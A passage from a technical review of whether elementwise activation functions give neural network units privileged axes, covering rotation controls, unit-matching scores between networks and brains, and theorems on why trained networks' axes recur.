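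Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, restate this as a lemma titled "the activation fixes the privileged basis". Their technical report hasn't appeared in a journal or at a conference, and they wrote it with an AI model, but the lemma is easy to check and they credit it to work going back to 1992. They use a power series to find which rescalings are possible. If σ(z) = a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … and multiplying the input by a non-zero c multiplies the output by c, then caₖ = cᵏaₖ for every k. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have a non-zero a₂, so c = c² and c can only be 1. The function tanh has only odd powers, so c = c³ and c can also be −1.

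The table combines these results with those Godfrey and colleagues derive. The last column gives the permitted changes that are also rotations or reflections.

| Activation function | Permitted changes before it | Permitted rotations and reflections |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | All |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings | Permutations |
| Sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | Permutations | Permutations |
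| tanh | Permutations and sign flips | Permutations and sign flips |
| Gaussian bump, e^(−z²/2) | Permutations and sign flips | Permutations and sign flips |
| Power, zᵈ with d of 2 or more | Permutations and non-zero rescalings | Permutations and sign flips |
| Gated layer (SwiGLU, GeGLU) | Permutations, and non-zero rescalings of the linear branch | Permutations, and sign flips of the linear branch |

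Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. It belongs with ReLU for any slope other than 1, even 0.99, although a layer with that slope is almost linear and a rotation would do very little harm. This is because membership in the groups depends only on whether a change can be undone perfectly, not on how much harm it would do. The groups can also leave out changes that need a constant as well as a matrix. Li and colleagues point out that the sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so a network can flip the sign of a sigmoid unit's input if the next layer's bias absorbs the 1.

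The gated layers in the last row matter because many recent language models use them, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. A gated layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them after applying an activation function to one of them:

h = SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The second factor, W_u x, is the linear branch. A researcher can multiply a unit's linear branch by any non-zero number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out. The gate has no such freedom. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that rescaling W_g changes the layer's function, because SiLU(cz) is not c SiLU(z).

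The multiplier for the linear branch can be negative, so the sign of a gated unit's activation is arbitrary. If a unit reaches +8 on French text and −3 on computer code, an equivalent network has a unit that reaches −8 on French and +3 on code. Researchers using a score based on a unit's strongest positive responses, such as precision, would classify the first as a French unit and the second as a code unit. For gated layers, they should therefore look at both ends of a unit's range or use a score that ignores sign, such as the absolute value of a correlation.

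Every row except the first still picks out the same axes, because a permitted change can move, stretch or flip a unit but can't mix it with another. This restriction comes from applying the function to each unit separately, and nonlinearity alone isn't enough to produce it. For example, the nonlinear function z tanh(‖z‖)/‖z‖ shortens each activation vector by an amount that depends only on its length, without changing its direction. Rotating the vector before applying this function gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, so the function has no preferred axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) studies activation functions that don't depend on a coordinate system and contrasts them with elementwise ones, whose effect depends on particular directions.

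### Rotating before and after the activation

So far, A has acted on the vector before the activation function. A researcher who runs a rotation control usually rotates the recorded activations, so the rotation comes after the function. The two operations are easy to confuse but have very different consequences.

The next layer can always undo a rotation applied after the activation function. If h = ReLU(W₁x) and the next layer computes W₂h, then rotating h to Qh and changing W₂ to W₂Qᵀ gives exactly the same output. In the numerical example, ReLU acts on (5, 0) before the rotation turns it into (3, −4), so the −4 still reaches the next layer. This works for ReLU, tanh and any other activation function, so it doesn't show whether a layer's axes are special or arbitrary. A linear decoder's output is independent of the coordinates for the same reason.

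Being able to rotate a ReLU network's activations and adjust the next weights without changing the function doesn't show that its units are arbitrary. The rotated layer contains a −4, which a layer ending in ReLU can't produce. Preserving the function therefore requires an extra rotation between the activation function and the next layer's weights, and that changes the architecture. In the linear network, QW₁ was just another set of first-layer weights, so the architecture stayed the same. A better test is whether the changed network still fits the original architecture.

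An argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) passes this test. A word embedding is a table with one vector for each word. Applying a random invertible matrix M to every vector in the table and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different axes. The transformed table is still an ordinary table of vectors, so the original axes are arbitrary.

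### An incentive without a guarantee

Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such an embedding a non-privileged basis. Another of their examples is the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to. A layer has a privileged basis if something about the architecture makes its axes special, most often an elementwise activation function. Their examples include the units of convolutional networks and those in a transformer's MLP layers, which apply an activation function between two sets of weights. They normally reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of a privileged basis, and argue that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense in such a basis.

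Special axes give features an incentive to line up with units, but features often don't.

A simple case shows why training might favor features that align with unit axes. Suppose a feature has the value 1 when it is present, but the weighted sum that tracks it fluctuates between 0 and 0.2 when it is absent. If the feature has a unit to itself, the layer can subtract 0.2 and apply ReLU, so the unit outputs 0 whenever the feature is absent. If the feature shares its unit with a second feature, the threshold applies to their sum. When the second feature is present, the sum is well above the threshold, and the fluctuations in the first pass through. ReLU can therefore remove these fluctuations more reliably when the feature lies along an axis.

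Other pressures, such as having more features to represent than units, can outweigh this one. Some computations also require a unit to mix features. For example, a unit that should fire only when an image contains both fur and a snout has to add the two together before the threshold. Whether that unit counts as aligned depends on which features the researcher decided to look for, since it is aligned if "fur and snout" is treated as a single feature.

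Whether a particular unit detects curves is therefore a question about the network rather than about a choice of coordinates, but the mathematics doesn't show that the unit does detect them.

### Trying to undo a rotation by retraining

The derivation proves that the next layer can't undo most rotations exactly for every possible input. But a real network only has to handle realistic inputs, and it may have several later layers, which could perhaps adapt well enough that the rotation hardly matters.

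Godfrey and colleagues tried this on a small five-layer convolutional network trained to classify tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They picked a layer and applied either a random permutation with positive rescalings or a random rotation just before its activation function. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data), as long as the original training. The network was about 87% accurate before the change. The permutations and rescalings reduced accuracy significantly less than the rotations did, as the theory predicts.

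Brown and colleagues ran a more demanding version on a network of the same type with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer's weighted sums, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to each later layer in turn, keeping the earlier ones rotated and frozen. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations. Accuracy fell considerably, and it fell further as they rotated later layers. It also fell considerably when they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, and rotating a later layer again reduced it more.

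For comparison, they gave the frozen layers random, untrained weights, and the error was similar. So after a random rotation, a trained layer was roughly as useful to the layers above it as an untrained one. This is striking because the rotation preserves every distance and angle between the weighted sums. It does damage only when ReLU sets negative values to zero along different axes from those used in training.

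Brown and colleagues conclude that the directions of individual neurons are significant and that an arbitrary basis can't take their place. This conclusion is right in one sense but limited in two ways.

The test only works if the rotated layer is frozen. QW₁ is just another weight matrix, so if the layer could train, it could learn to undo the rotation. The experiment therefore shows that weights trained with one set of axes work badly with another, but not that the architecture makes some features more likely than others to align with its axes.

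Second, a layer could fail this test even if none of its units is interpretable. Suppose every unit responds to a mix of ten features, but training has placed each unit's threshold at a point that separates images usefully. A random rotation would move those thresholds and do just as much harm as it would if the units were interpretable. The result rules out the idea that the units are mere coordinates, but it doesn't show whether each one detects a single feature or a useful mix. Godfrey and colleagues directly tested interpretability under rotation, which relates to whether trained units score better than random directions.

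Rotation could do more damage in later layers even if those layers are no more closely tied to their units than early ones. When a researcher rotates a late layer, fewer layers remain to compensate for the damage, and in the successive version, more rotations have also accumulated. Early layers are also easier to do without. Brown and colleagues note that earlier work had replaced the early layers of a vision network with random ones with little loss in performance.

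### Different training runs, different axes

If the activation function fixes the axes, we might expect two networks with the same architecture to put the same features on them, apart from the order of the units. Brown and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks from different random starting weights. They paired each unit in one network with a unit in the other to maximize the total correlation between partners. If the networks differed only in the order of their units, the average correlation would be 1.

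The match between two trained networks' units was far below 1, and making the networks up to 32 times as wide barely changed it. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks even matched less well than two with random weights. Networks therefore need suitable axes, but many different sets of axes seem to be suitable. When two networks shared the same frozen first two blocks of layers, their later units matched considerably better, so the axes of early layers seem to influence those of later layers.

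Godfrey and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different method. They joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer. When this layer could take any weighted sums of the units, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer when the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale units. They conclude that reordering and rescaling account for much of the difference between independently trained networks, though not all of it.

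These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups measured different things. A combined network can classify well even if its units match poorly, provided its later layers tolerate errors. Brown and colleagues found evidence of such tolerance in a related test, where wider networks lost less accuracy when their trained weights were averaged with random ones. Accuracy after joining can therefore overstate how well two networks' units match, and the correlation between matched units is a more direct measure.

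### The case for ignoring coordinates

Some interpretability researchers have argued that a good explanation of a network shouldn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it. They treat a network as a chain of states, each computed from the one before by xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ). We can describe any state in new coordinates, x′ᵢ = g(xᵢ), where g is reversible, and apply g⁻¹ before computing the next state, without changing the network's overall behaviour. If a method finds a "curve detector" in only one of these descriptions, they argue, the detector is a feature of that description rather than of the network.

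This allows more than rotations, since g can also bend and twist the space. Near any one point, the only thing that all smooth, reversible changes preserve is the rank of a layer's map, meaning the number of independent ways its output can vary. The rank can be informative, because if a layer with 512 units depends on the previous layer only through 22 numbers, that is true in every coordinate system. These changes also preserve some global facts, such as whether the inputs that lead to a given output form a line or a closed loop.

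If every reversible change of coordinates is allowed, we lose both single-unit selectivity and linear decoding as useful measures. Suppose a feature is present exactly when an activation vector lies inside a circle. No linear decoder can read it well in the original coordinates. After a reversible change to polar coordinates, distance from the circle's centre is one of the coordinates, and a linear decoder needs only a threshold on it. Allowing all such changes would make any feature count as easy to read out as long as the activations contain the information about it.

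Without coordinates, the question of a feature hierarchy would nearly disappear. In a network where each layer depends only on the one before, a later layer can't contain information about the image that the earlier layer lacked, so information about a feature can only fall or stay the same with depth. When people say that later layers detect more complex features, they mean that those layers put the features in a more usable form, and "usable" has to refer to what a unit or a weighted sum can do.

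The usual reply is that the architecture has already chosen the coordinates. ReLU acts on particular axes, and the derivation above shows how few alternatives it leaves. Other candidates for a source of special axes are weaker. The random starting weights usually come from a bell-shaped distribution that looks the same from every direction. The input data may have natural axes of its own, but the first set of weights can mix them freely. (An exception is position. A convolutional layer can scramble the pixels inside its window, but it can't scramble different parts of the image, and a transformer similarly keeps track of which position in the text each vector belongs to.)

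ReLU rules out rotations only if we insist on describing the next step as a matrix followed by ReLU. Defenders of coordinate freedom can point out that if the description may include any reversible function, ReLU can be rewritten in the new coordinates like everything else. But this argument seems to prove too much, because the rewritten network no longer consists of the weighted sums and simple thresholds that the computer carries out and training adjusts. If the aim is to explain how this network computes its answer, as opposed to which answer it gives, the explanation has to cover its activation function.

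A reasonable compromise is to allow only changes that preserve the network's architecture. For ReLU networks, these are usually just permutations and rescalings, but some special weights allow others. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, its incoming weights can be anything without affecting the output. Such exact cases are rare, but units with little effect on the output may not be, since researchers can often delete many units from a trained network with little loss of accuracy. So even though ReLU fixes the axes, two networks could behave almost identically while these units have quite different selectivity.

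## Are trained units better than random directions?

An activation function such as ReLU rules out most changes of axes, but training determines what each unit responds to. The natural way to judge whether the trained units are special is to compare them with a random set of axes in the same layer.

A rotation control compares trained units with random directions. The researcher scores the trained units for selectivity, multiplies every recorded activation vector by a random orthogonal matrix, and scores the coordinates of the rotated vectors in the same way. Repeating this with other random matrices shows how much the score varies by chance. Rotation preserves the information in the layer as a whole, so any difference in the score comes from the choice of axes.

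Researchers have compared trained units with random directions on two kinds of score. One counts the units that match features people have names for, such as "dog" or "striped". The other measures how closely the units match those of a separately trained network. The two scores can disagree, because two networks could share units that nobody can describe, or each could have easily described units for different things.

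Either way, units can easily beat random directions and still be poorly aligned with features. In a layer with 512 units, a random direction typically has a projection of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04 onto any given feature direction. A unit 70 degrees away from the feature direction has a projection of 0.34, about eight times as large.

### Do units match named features?

Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether units were special in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked at the images with the largest projections onto random directions in a layer and judged by eye whether those images had something in common. The images often did, as did those that most strongly activated single units.

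The top images for a random direction can look alike because the layer places similar images close together. Two images' projections onto any direction can't differ by more than the distance ‖x − x′‖ between their activation vectors x and x′. If a layer places pictures of dogs close together and one dog is at the top of the list, others are likely to be near it. The strongest responses can also mislead. In the earlier two-feature example, a rotated unit kept perfect precision for a feature it had become much worse at detecting.

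David Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection* (2017). They counted the units in AlexNet's fifth layer that matched a concept from a fixed list, and the count fell as they rotated the axes.

Their method uses a set of images called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels that show each colour, texture, object or scene. As Godfrey and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

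1. Run every image through the network and keep the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations across all images and positions.
2. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image, which gives a mask of the regions where the unit was most active.
3. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either one covers, and the unit counts as a detector if this exceeds 0.04.

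Suppose a concept and a unit's mask each cover 0.5% of the pixels. A mask placed at random would score about 0.0025, so the cutoff of 0.04 is 16 times the chance score. However, a unit can reach the cutoff with less than 8% of its mask on the concept. Units that pass are related to the concept, but many would fail the stricter tests that Gale and colleagues applied to "object detectors".

The two findings are compatible because the tests measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues let a viewer look for any common theme in a few top images, and people are good at finding themes. Bau and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance, required the activation to fall on the right part of the image, and counted how many units passed. A random direction can have top images that share a theme and still match no single concept well enough to count. The second test is better evidence about the axes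 because it applies the same rule to trained units and random directions, although it can miss a real feature that isn't on the list.

### Partial rotations, with and without ReLU

Bau and colleagues also rotated the native axes part of the way to a random set, using a fractional power Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation Q). In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by 90 degrees, Q^0.5 turns them by 45. In higher dimensions, a rotation turns separate planes by different angles, and raising it to the power α multiplies every angle by α.

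After half of a random rotation, the new axes are still partly aligned with the old ones. For a wide layer, the average projection of a new axis onto the old axis it came from is sin(πα)/(πα), where α is the fraction of the rotation applied. This is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 0.75, and it reaches zero only at α = 1. If the native axes are special, we should therefore expect a score to fall slowly at first and then faster.

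Godfrey and colleagues used the same method to test whether the advantage of native axes depends on an activation function. They compared three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. In the first, ResNet-50, each block receives x, computes g(x) and passes on ReLU(x + g(x)). The second was a modified ResNet-50 that they trained to pass on x + g(x), without the ReLU. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at this point.

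In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units at the final block's output fell as α increased, as in AlexNet. In the modified network, it stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, it rose, so native units were interpretable less often than random directions.

The contrast between the two ResNets is good evidence that ReLU matters, but it isn't conclusive. The networks without the final activation function had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so rotation could remove fewer. The ordinary ResNet-50 also used pretrained weights from a different training run. That could explain why the overall counts differed, but it less easily explains why rotation lowered the count in only one of the two ResNets.

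The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If its axes were arbitrary, the curve should be flat, so the rise suggests that they are unusual in some way. Perhaps a few units vary much more than the rest. Suppose a layer has 400 units, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with 1. After a random rotation, the large unit contributes about 100/√400 = 5 to the standard deviation of a typical new unit, while the others together contribute about 1. If the large unit detected grass, roughly half of the new units would respond to grass and the other half to its absence. The count of interpretable units could rise from one to nearly 200 without the layer representing anything new. Counting distinct concepts instead of units would avoid most of this inflation.

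Godfrey and colleagues found that the share of interpretable units also tended to rise with rotation inside the blocks of the ordinary and modified ResNet-50, a result they call surprising. This complicates the explanation based on ReLU, because the blocks contain ReLUs in both networks. A nearby activation function is therefore not enough to make units more interpretable than random directions.

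### Matching units between networks

Researchers can avoid relying on named concepts by testing whether separately trained networks learn the same units. If the axes were arbitrary, two networks might represent the same information in randomly rotated coordinates, and one network's units would match the other's no better than rotated versions of them would.

In an early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and matched units between them one to one, one to many, and in groups. One-to-one matching is the strictest of the three, but it requires layers with equal numbers of units.

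Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, remove this restriction by letting a unit divide its match among several partners. Their score works as follows:

1. Show the same stimuli to both networks and list each unit's responses.
2. Subtract each unit's mean response and scale its list to length one, so that the product of two lists is their correlation.
3. Give each of the Nₓ units in the first layer a total weight of 1/Nₓ to distribute, and require each of the N_y units in the second to receive a total of 1/N_y.
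4. Find the distribution that makes the weighted average correlation as high as possible. This average is the score.

The score is the largest possible value of Σ Pᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in the first layer and unit j in the second, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair.

Suppose the first layer has two units and the second has three. The first unit's correlations with the three are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the second unit's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each unit in the first layer has a weight of 1/2, and each in the second must receive 1/3. The best arrangement assigns 1/3 from the first unit to the first of the three, 1/3 from the second unit to the third, and 1/6 from each to the middle one. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.8/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/6 = 0.75.

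When the layers are the same size, splitting brings no benefit, so the best matching is an ordinary one-to-one matching. Two lists scaled to length one with correlation c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so a score of s converts to a distance of √(2 − 2s) between layers. This distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third layer is never shorter than going directly.

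Khosla and Williams show that matching every unit with its best partner and taking the average, though simpler than soft matching, favours wide layers. In their example, two layers of three units have nothing in common, and a third layer contains copies of all six. Best-partner matching gives each small layer a perfect score of 1 with the large one. Soft matching gives 0.5, because half of the large layer's units have no counterpart in the small one.

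Since the score depends on individual units, rotation can change it. In AlexNet's first layer, for example, many of the 64 filters visibly detect edges, but after a random rotation hardly any do. Similarity measures that ignore rotation treat the two sets of filters as identical.

For deeper layers, they rotated one network's activations by Q^α and measured how its soft matching score with the other network changed. They first compared copies of ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. In both an early and a late layer, the match was best in the native axes and declined gradually with rotation. The pattern was the same when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, a different convolutional network, and when they trained one network on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs instead of ten.

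This shows that the axes are not arbitrary, since nothing about the choice of Q should favour another network's units. It does not show how much of the advantage comes from training. Even in untrained networks, two ReLU units with similar incoming weights respond similarly, whereas a rotated unit is a sum of many ReLU units and may resemble none of them. Running the same control on untrained networks would help separate the effect of training from that of the ReLU. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) includes such a test for language models.

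### A different baseline, a different conclusion

The ResNet20 result seems to conflict with what Brown and colleagues found. In the same kind of network, trained pairs mostly matched less well than pairs with random weights.

The disagreement comes mainly from the baselines. Rotating a trained network's activations changes only the axes, while replacing the network with an untrained one also changes the overall arrangement of stimuli. Untrained units may match well for uninteresting reasons, for instance if many of them respond mostly to image brightness. Training could then make units more varied and harder to match while still making the native axes better than rotated ones.

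The rotated baseline is the more direct test of whether axes recur. But the untrained baseline is a reason not to treat a high correlation between matched units as evidence of shared learning.

The size of the match matters as well as whether it beats chance. Godfrey and colleagues compared 32 pairs of small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, at each of four activation layers. They used two similarity scores, one that allows only reordering and rescaling of units and one that allows any rotation.

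| Activation layer | Reordering and rescaling only | Any rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Third | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Fourth | 0.49 | 0.58 |

In both columns, a score of 1 means a perfect match. In the middle column, unrelated units would score at least 0.29, not 0, because the score depends on distance and even unrelated responses are only a limited distance apart. The third layer's 0.44 is therefore a modest match. It corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.38 between the scaled responses of matched units, compared with about 0.71 in the first layer.

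Allowing any rotation improves the match in every layer, so some of what the networks share doesn't lie along corresponding units. But even then, similarity falls over the first three layers. The layers as a whole therefore become less alike, so the poorer match between later units isn't evidence that only their axes have diverged.

### Do the axes recur in brains?

The same approach works when a brain replaces the second network. Khosla and Williams used brain scans of four people who had each seen 1,000 photographs three times. They compared three high-level visual streams in these scans with the second-to-last layer of four image classifiers (two convolutional networks, one vision transformer, and one that combined the two designs). The ventral stream supports object recognition, while researchers traditionally link the dorsal and lateral streams to other functions, such as guiding actions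 and perceiving social situations.

When a ridge decoder predicted each voxel from all of a layer's units, the scores were similar across classifiers and streams. With soft matching, however, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all the classifiers matched the ventral stream better than the other two streams.

Khosla and Williams point out that this is what researchers would expect of networks trained to recognise objects. That is reassuring, but a measure isn't necessarily more accurate because it gives the expected ranking. A voxel also combines the activity of a very large number of neurons, so its tuning depends on which neurons happen to be neighbours. A match between units and voxels shows that the network's axes resemble the brain's at that scale, not that single units resemble single neurons. The resemblance could arise if neurons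 with similar tuning are close together.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) address this question in both visual and auditory cortex in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They object that popular methods in neuroscience study the geometry of a population's responses and ignore the tuning of individual neurons. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, cite this work as showing that brains and networks can agree in their native axes, with systematically aligned tuning in single units, filters or voxels. If the agreement holds for both vision and hearing, it is less likely to be peculiar to images, where edge detectors are common in both brains and networks.

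### Why hard tasks might force axes to match

Yamins and Nayebi also try to explain why axes would recur. They start from the contravariance principle, an idea from earlier work by Rosa Cao and Yamins that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. They turn this into theorems about networks that have the same general layout and use either ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

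The main theorem concerns two networks, A and B, and the weighted sums z that a layer computes just before its activation function. It needs the following premises.

**Affine agreement at two successive layers.** An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The theorem assumes that one such map, z_B = Tz_A + a, turns network A's weighted sums into network B's for every input without merging any two points, and that another does the same at the next layer. This assumption concerns whole populations, so on its own it allows the two networks' units to be completely different mixtures.

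**Axes whose nonlinearity is used.** A ReLU unit's nonlinearity counts as used if the unit's weighted sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and its outgoing weights aren't all zero. Otherwise, either a linear layer could do the same thing as the ReLU, or the unit has no effect on the next layer.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on how hard the task is. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of this layout can perform the task at a given level of error. If layer A has d units, the theorem guarantees that at least m/d of them have a matching unit in B. For a task that requires 384 used units in a layer of 512, it guarantees a match for at least 75% of the units. The guarantee covers the whole layer only if the task requires every unit.

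The proof relies on the sharp bend in ReLU at zero. Suppose A's layer has weighted sums z₁ and z₂, and B's are the same numbers rotated by 45 degrees, so that its units compute (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The two layers match up to an affine map. If A's next layer uses ReLU(z₁), its output bends along the line z₁ = 0. B's next layer can bend only along z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂. No weighted sum can move or remove these bends, so the next layers can't match up to an affine map. A and B can match at both layers only if the bends line up, so each used unit in A must have a counterpart in B that computes the same weighted sum up to a scale factor.

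The argument resembles the earlier derivation of the changes that ReLU permits, but it compares two networks instead of two versions of the same network. The definition of a match also allows a negative scale factor, so a unit active for curves in one network could match a unit active when curves are absent in the other.

**Minimal solutions.** The main theorem assumes the agreement between layers. Yamins and Nayebi try to derive it in a second theorem, which requires the networks to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant. According to this theorem, if two minimal networks agree at their final layer, their axes also match at every earlier layer, except for a set of weights that has zero probability under a uniform choice. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". They credit an AI model, ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, with helping to find key steps of the proof, and say they verified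 all the final proofs themselves.

### Which premises real networks may fail

Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that exact affine agreement is the least realistic premise, but they cite some evidence that real networks come close. In an experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues, AlexNet-like networks trained from different starting weights had activations that were nearly linear transformations of each other before each activation function, diverged after it, and matched closely again at the next layer. The divergence also suggests that the networks were using their nonlinearities, since otherwise the activations would still have matched after the activation function.

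The paper also proves versions of the theorem for approximate agreement, but their error terms contain constants that it doesn't calculate for real architectures, and these terms could be large. In the zippering bound, the possible mismatch grows at every step back from the final layer. If we assume five steps, a growth factor of 2 at each, 512 units and a required accuracy of 0.9, the guaranteed share of matching units is 1 − 200e², where e is the mismatch at the final layer. With a mismatch of only 0.07, the guarantee covers about 2% of units, although the rest may match too.

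Real tasks may also be too easy for the layers researchers use. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because ImageNet has many categories relative to the width of a typical layer and because larger language models keep improving. But pruning puts an upper limit on m/d. If a researcher can delete 60% of a layer's units and the network still reaches the chosen error level, m/d is at most 0.4. Since many trained networks tolerate heavy pruning, the guaranteed match could be much smaller than Yamins and Nayebi suggest. A stricter error target would raise m, so the size of the guaranteed match depends on how much error the researcher allows.

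Width matters in the same way. Brown and colleagues widened networks by a factor of up to 32 without improving the match between their units. At any error the narrow network can also reach, m is at most the narrow layer's width, so m/d is at most 1/32 in the widest network. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for that network, so the poor match doesn't contradict it.

The same redundancy makes minimality doubtful. Training doesn't sample weights uniformly, so it may also favour the exceptional weights that the zippering theorem excludes. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect this, but they leave both premises to future work. They also cite a study of recurrent networks by Ann Huang and colleagues (2025), in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across training runs but the weights more different. This result fits the general principle, although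 similar dynamics don't establish that individual units match.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure is "a bit moot", since on hard tasks agreement between populations should force agreement between units. The brain comparison by Khosla and Williams suggests otherwise, because their unit-level and population-level measures ranked the same networks differently. The theorem's premises may not hold for noisy brain scans and networks with redundant units. Those are the data researchers have, so the choice of measure still matters for now.

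Even if every premise held, the theorem would show only that two networks share axes, not that those axes correspond to named concepts such as curves or dogs. Two networks could have exactly the same layer of polysemantic units, which each respond to several apparently unrelated features. The rotation tests with named concepts are therefore still necessary, and their results so far depend on the layer. In an ordinary ResNet-50, units do better than random directions at the final output but not inside the blocks.

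## What training adds, and layers with no elementwise activation

A rotation control can show that trained units are more selective than random directions, but not why. Elementwise activation functions are the obvious candidate explanation because they act only along the unit axes. If they are the cause, applying them along different axes should make the activations line up with those axes instead.

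### Moving the activation function's axes

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a layer with few units. A normal layer applies tanh to each unit. Bird's layers applied it along other directions b₁, b₂ and so on. If these directions are perpendicular, this amounts to computing

f(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ.

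Each term projects the vector x onto one direction, applies tanh to the projection and multiplies that direction by the result. When the directions are the unit axes, the terms sum to ordinary elementwise tanh.

To find where the activation vectors clustered, Bird swept a cone around the plane through two of these directions. At each angle, Bird recorded the share of vectors within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre. In an autoencoder for handwritten digits, this share was very low at every angle before training. After training, it rose and fell in step with the new axes, in some planes by around 90% of the images. In another network, Bird found no such pattern along random axes and only one small peak along the unit axes.

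The activation function came after the layer that Bird measured, not before it, so it couldn't have shaped the vectors directly. Training must have adjusted the earlier weights to suit the function. Bird also used gradient descent with momentum, a training method that has no preferred axes.

However, the clusters didn't always lie on the axes. Some lay midway between them, which Bird calls anti-alignment. An activation vector midway between two axes activates both units equally, so the result shows that activations are arranged around the function's axes, but not that each axis represents one feature. Bird found some axes that seemed meaningful. One had its most negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as a contrast between water and sky on one side and woodland on the other. But these examples were hand-picked, and other axes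 showed no such pattern.

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird went further and removed the special axes altogether, comparing ordinary tanh with tanh(‖x‖)x/‖x‖, the rotation-symmetric function from the section on activation functions. The two agree exactly for vectors on a unit axis and differ elsewhere. For example, ordinary tanh maps (2, 0.5) to (0.96, 0.46), which increases the vector's angle to the first axis from 14 to 26 degrees. The symmetric version maps it to (0.94, 0.23), which shortens the vector but keeps its direction.

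Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR photographs and examined a layer of 18 units. The activation vectors clustered tightly along the unit axes or midway between them with ordinary tanh, but stayed spread out with the symmetric function. Leaky ReLU and a symmetric counterpart gave a similar contrast, so the effect doesn't depend on tanh levelling off at large values. Deeper networks with the symmetric function formed some clusters, but these had no consistent relation to the unit axes.

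It is less clear how many images joined the beams. Bird counted the activation vectors close to each plane through two unit axes. With ordinary tanh, the total over all planes rose during training from about 2,000 to about 200,000, which Bird takes as a sign that most images had joined. But an image on one unit axis is counted 17 times, once for each plane that contains the axis. If all 200,000 points came from such images, only about 12,000 of CIFAR's 50,000 training images would have joined.

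These networks are tiny, and Bird judged the patterns largely by eye. But the networks in each comparison differed only in the activation function, so the results are good evidence that an elementwise function is enough to draw activations towards its axes.

### Whether the axes help performance

Bird's preliminary results also linked the beams to higher reconstruction error, so organising activations around the axes may not always help a network. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that privileged axes do help with classification. They trained 180 networks of two architectures to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network's second objective was to make one layer's axes either as similar as possible to a reference network's or as different as possible, as measured by soft matching.

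Srivastava and colleagues found that networks trained towards the reference axes classified photographs more accurately than those trained away from them at every layer they tested. The difference was larger in later layers. They conclude that privileged axes improve performance in networks with constraints such as elementwise activation functions.

This may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. A soft matching score also falls when two layers carry different information, so training away from the reference may have discouraged useful information as well as particular axes. Training towards it also gave the network information from another network that could already do the task. A cleaner test would compare training towards the reference layer with training towards a randomly rotated copy of it. The two targets would contain the same information, so a difference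 in accuracy would be much easier to attribute to the axes.

### Small and large starting weights

Units can end up with very different selectivity even when the activation function and task are the same. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, 2022) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on images of a blurred blob. The network had to classify the blob by its horizontal position in task A and by its vertical position in task B, and an extra input indicated which task applied. They varied the size of the random starting weights.

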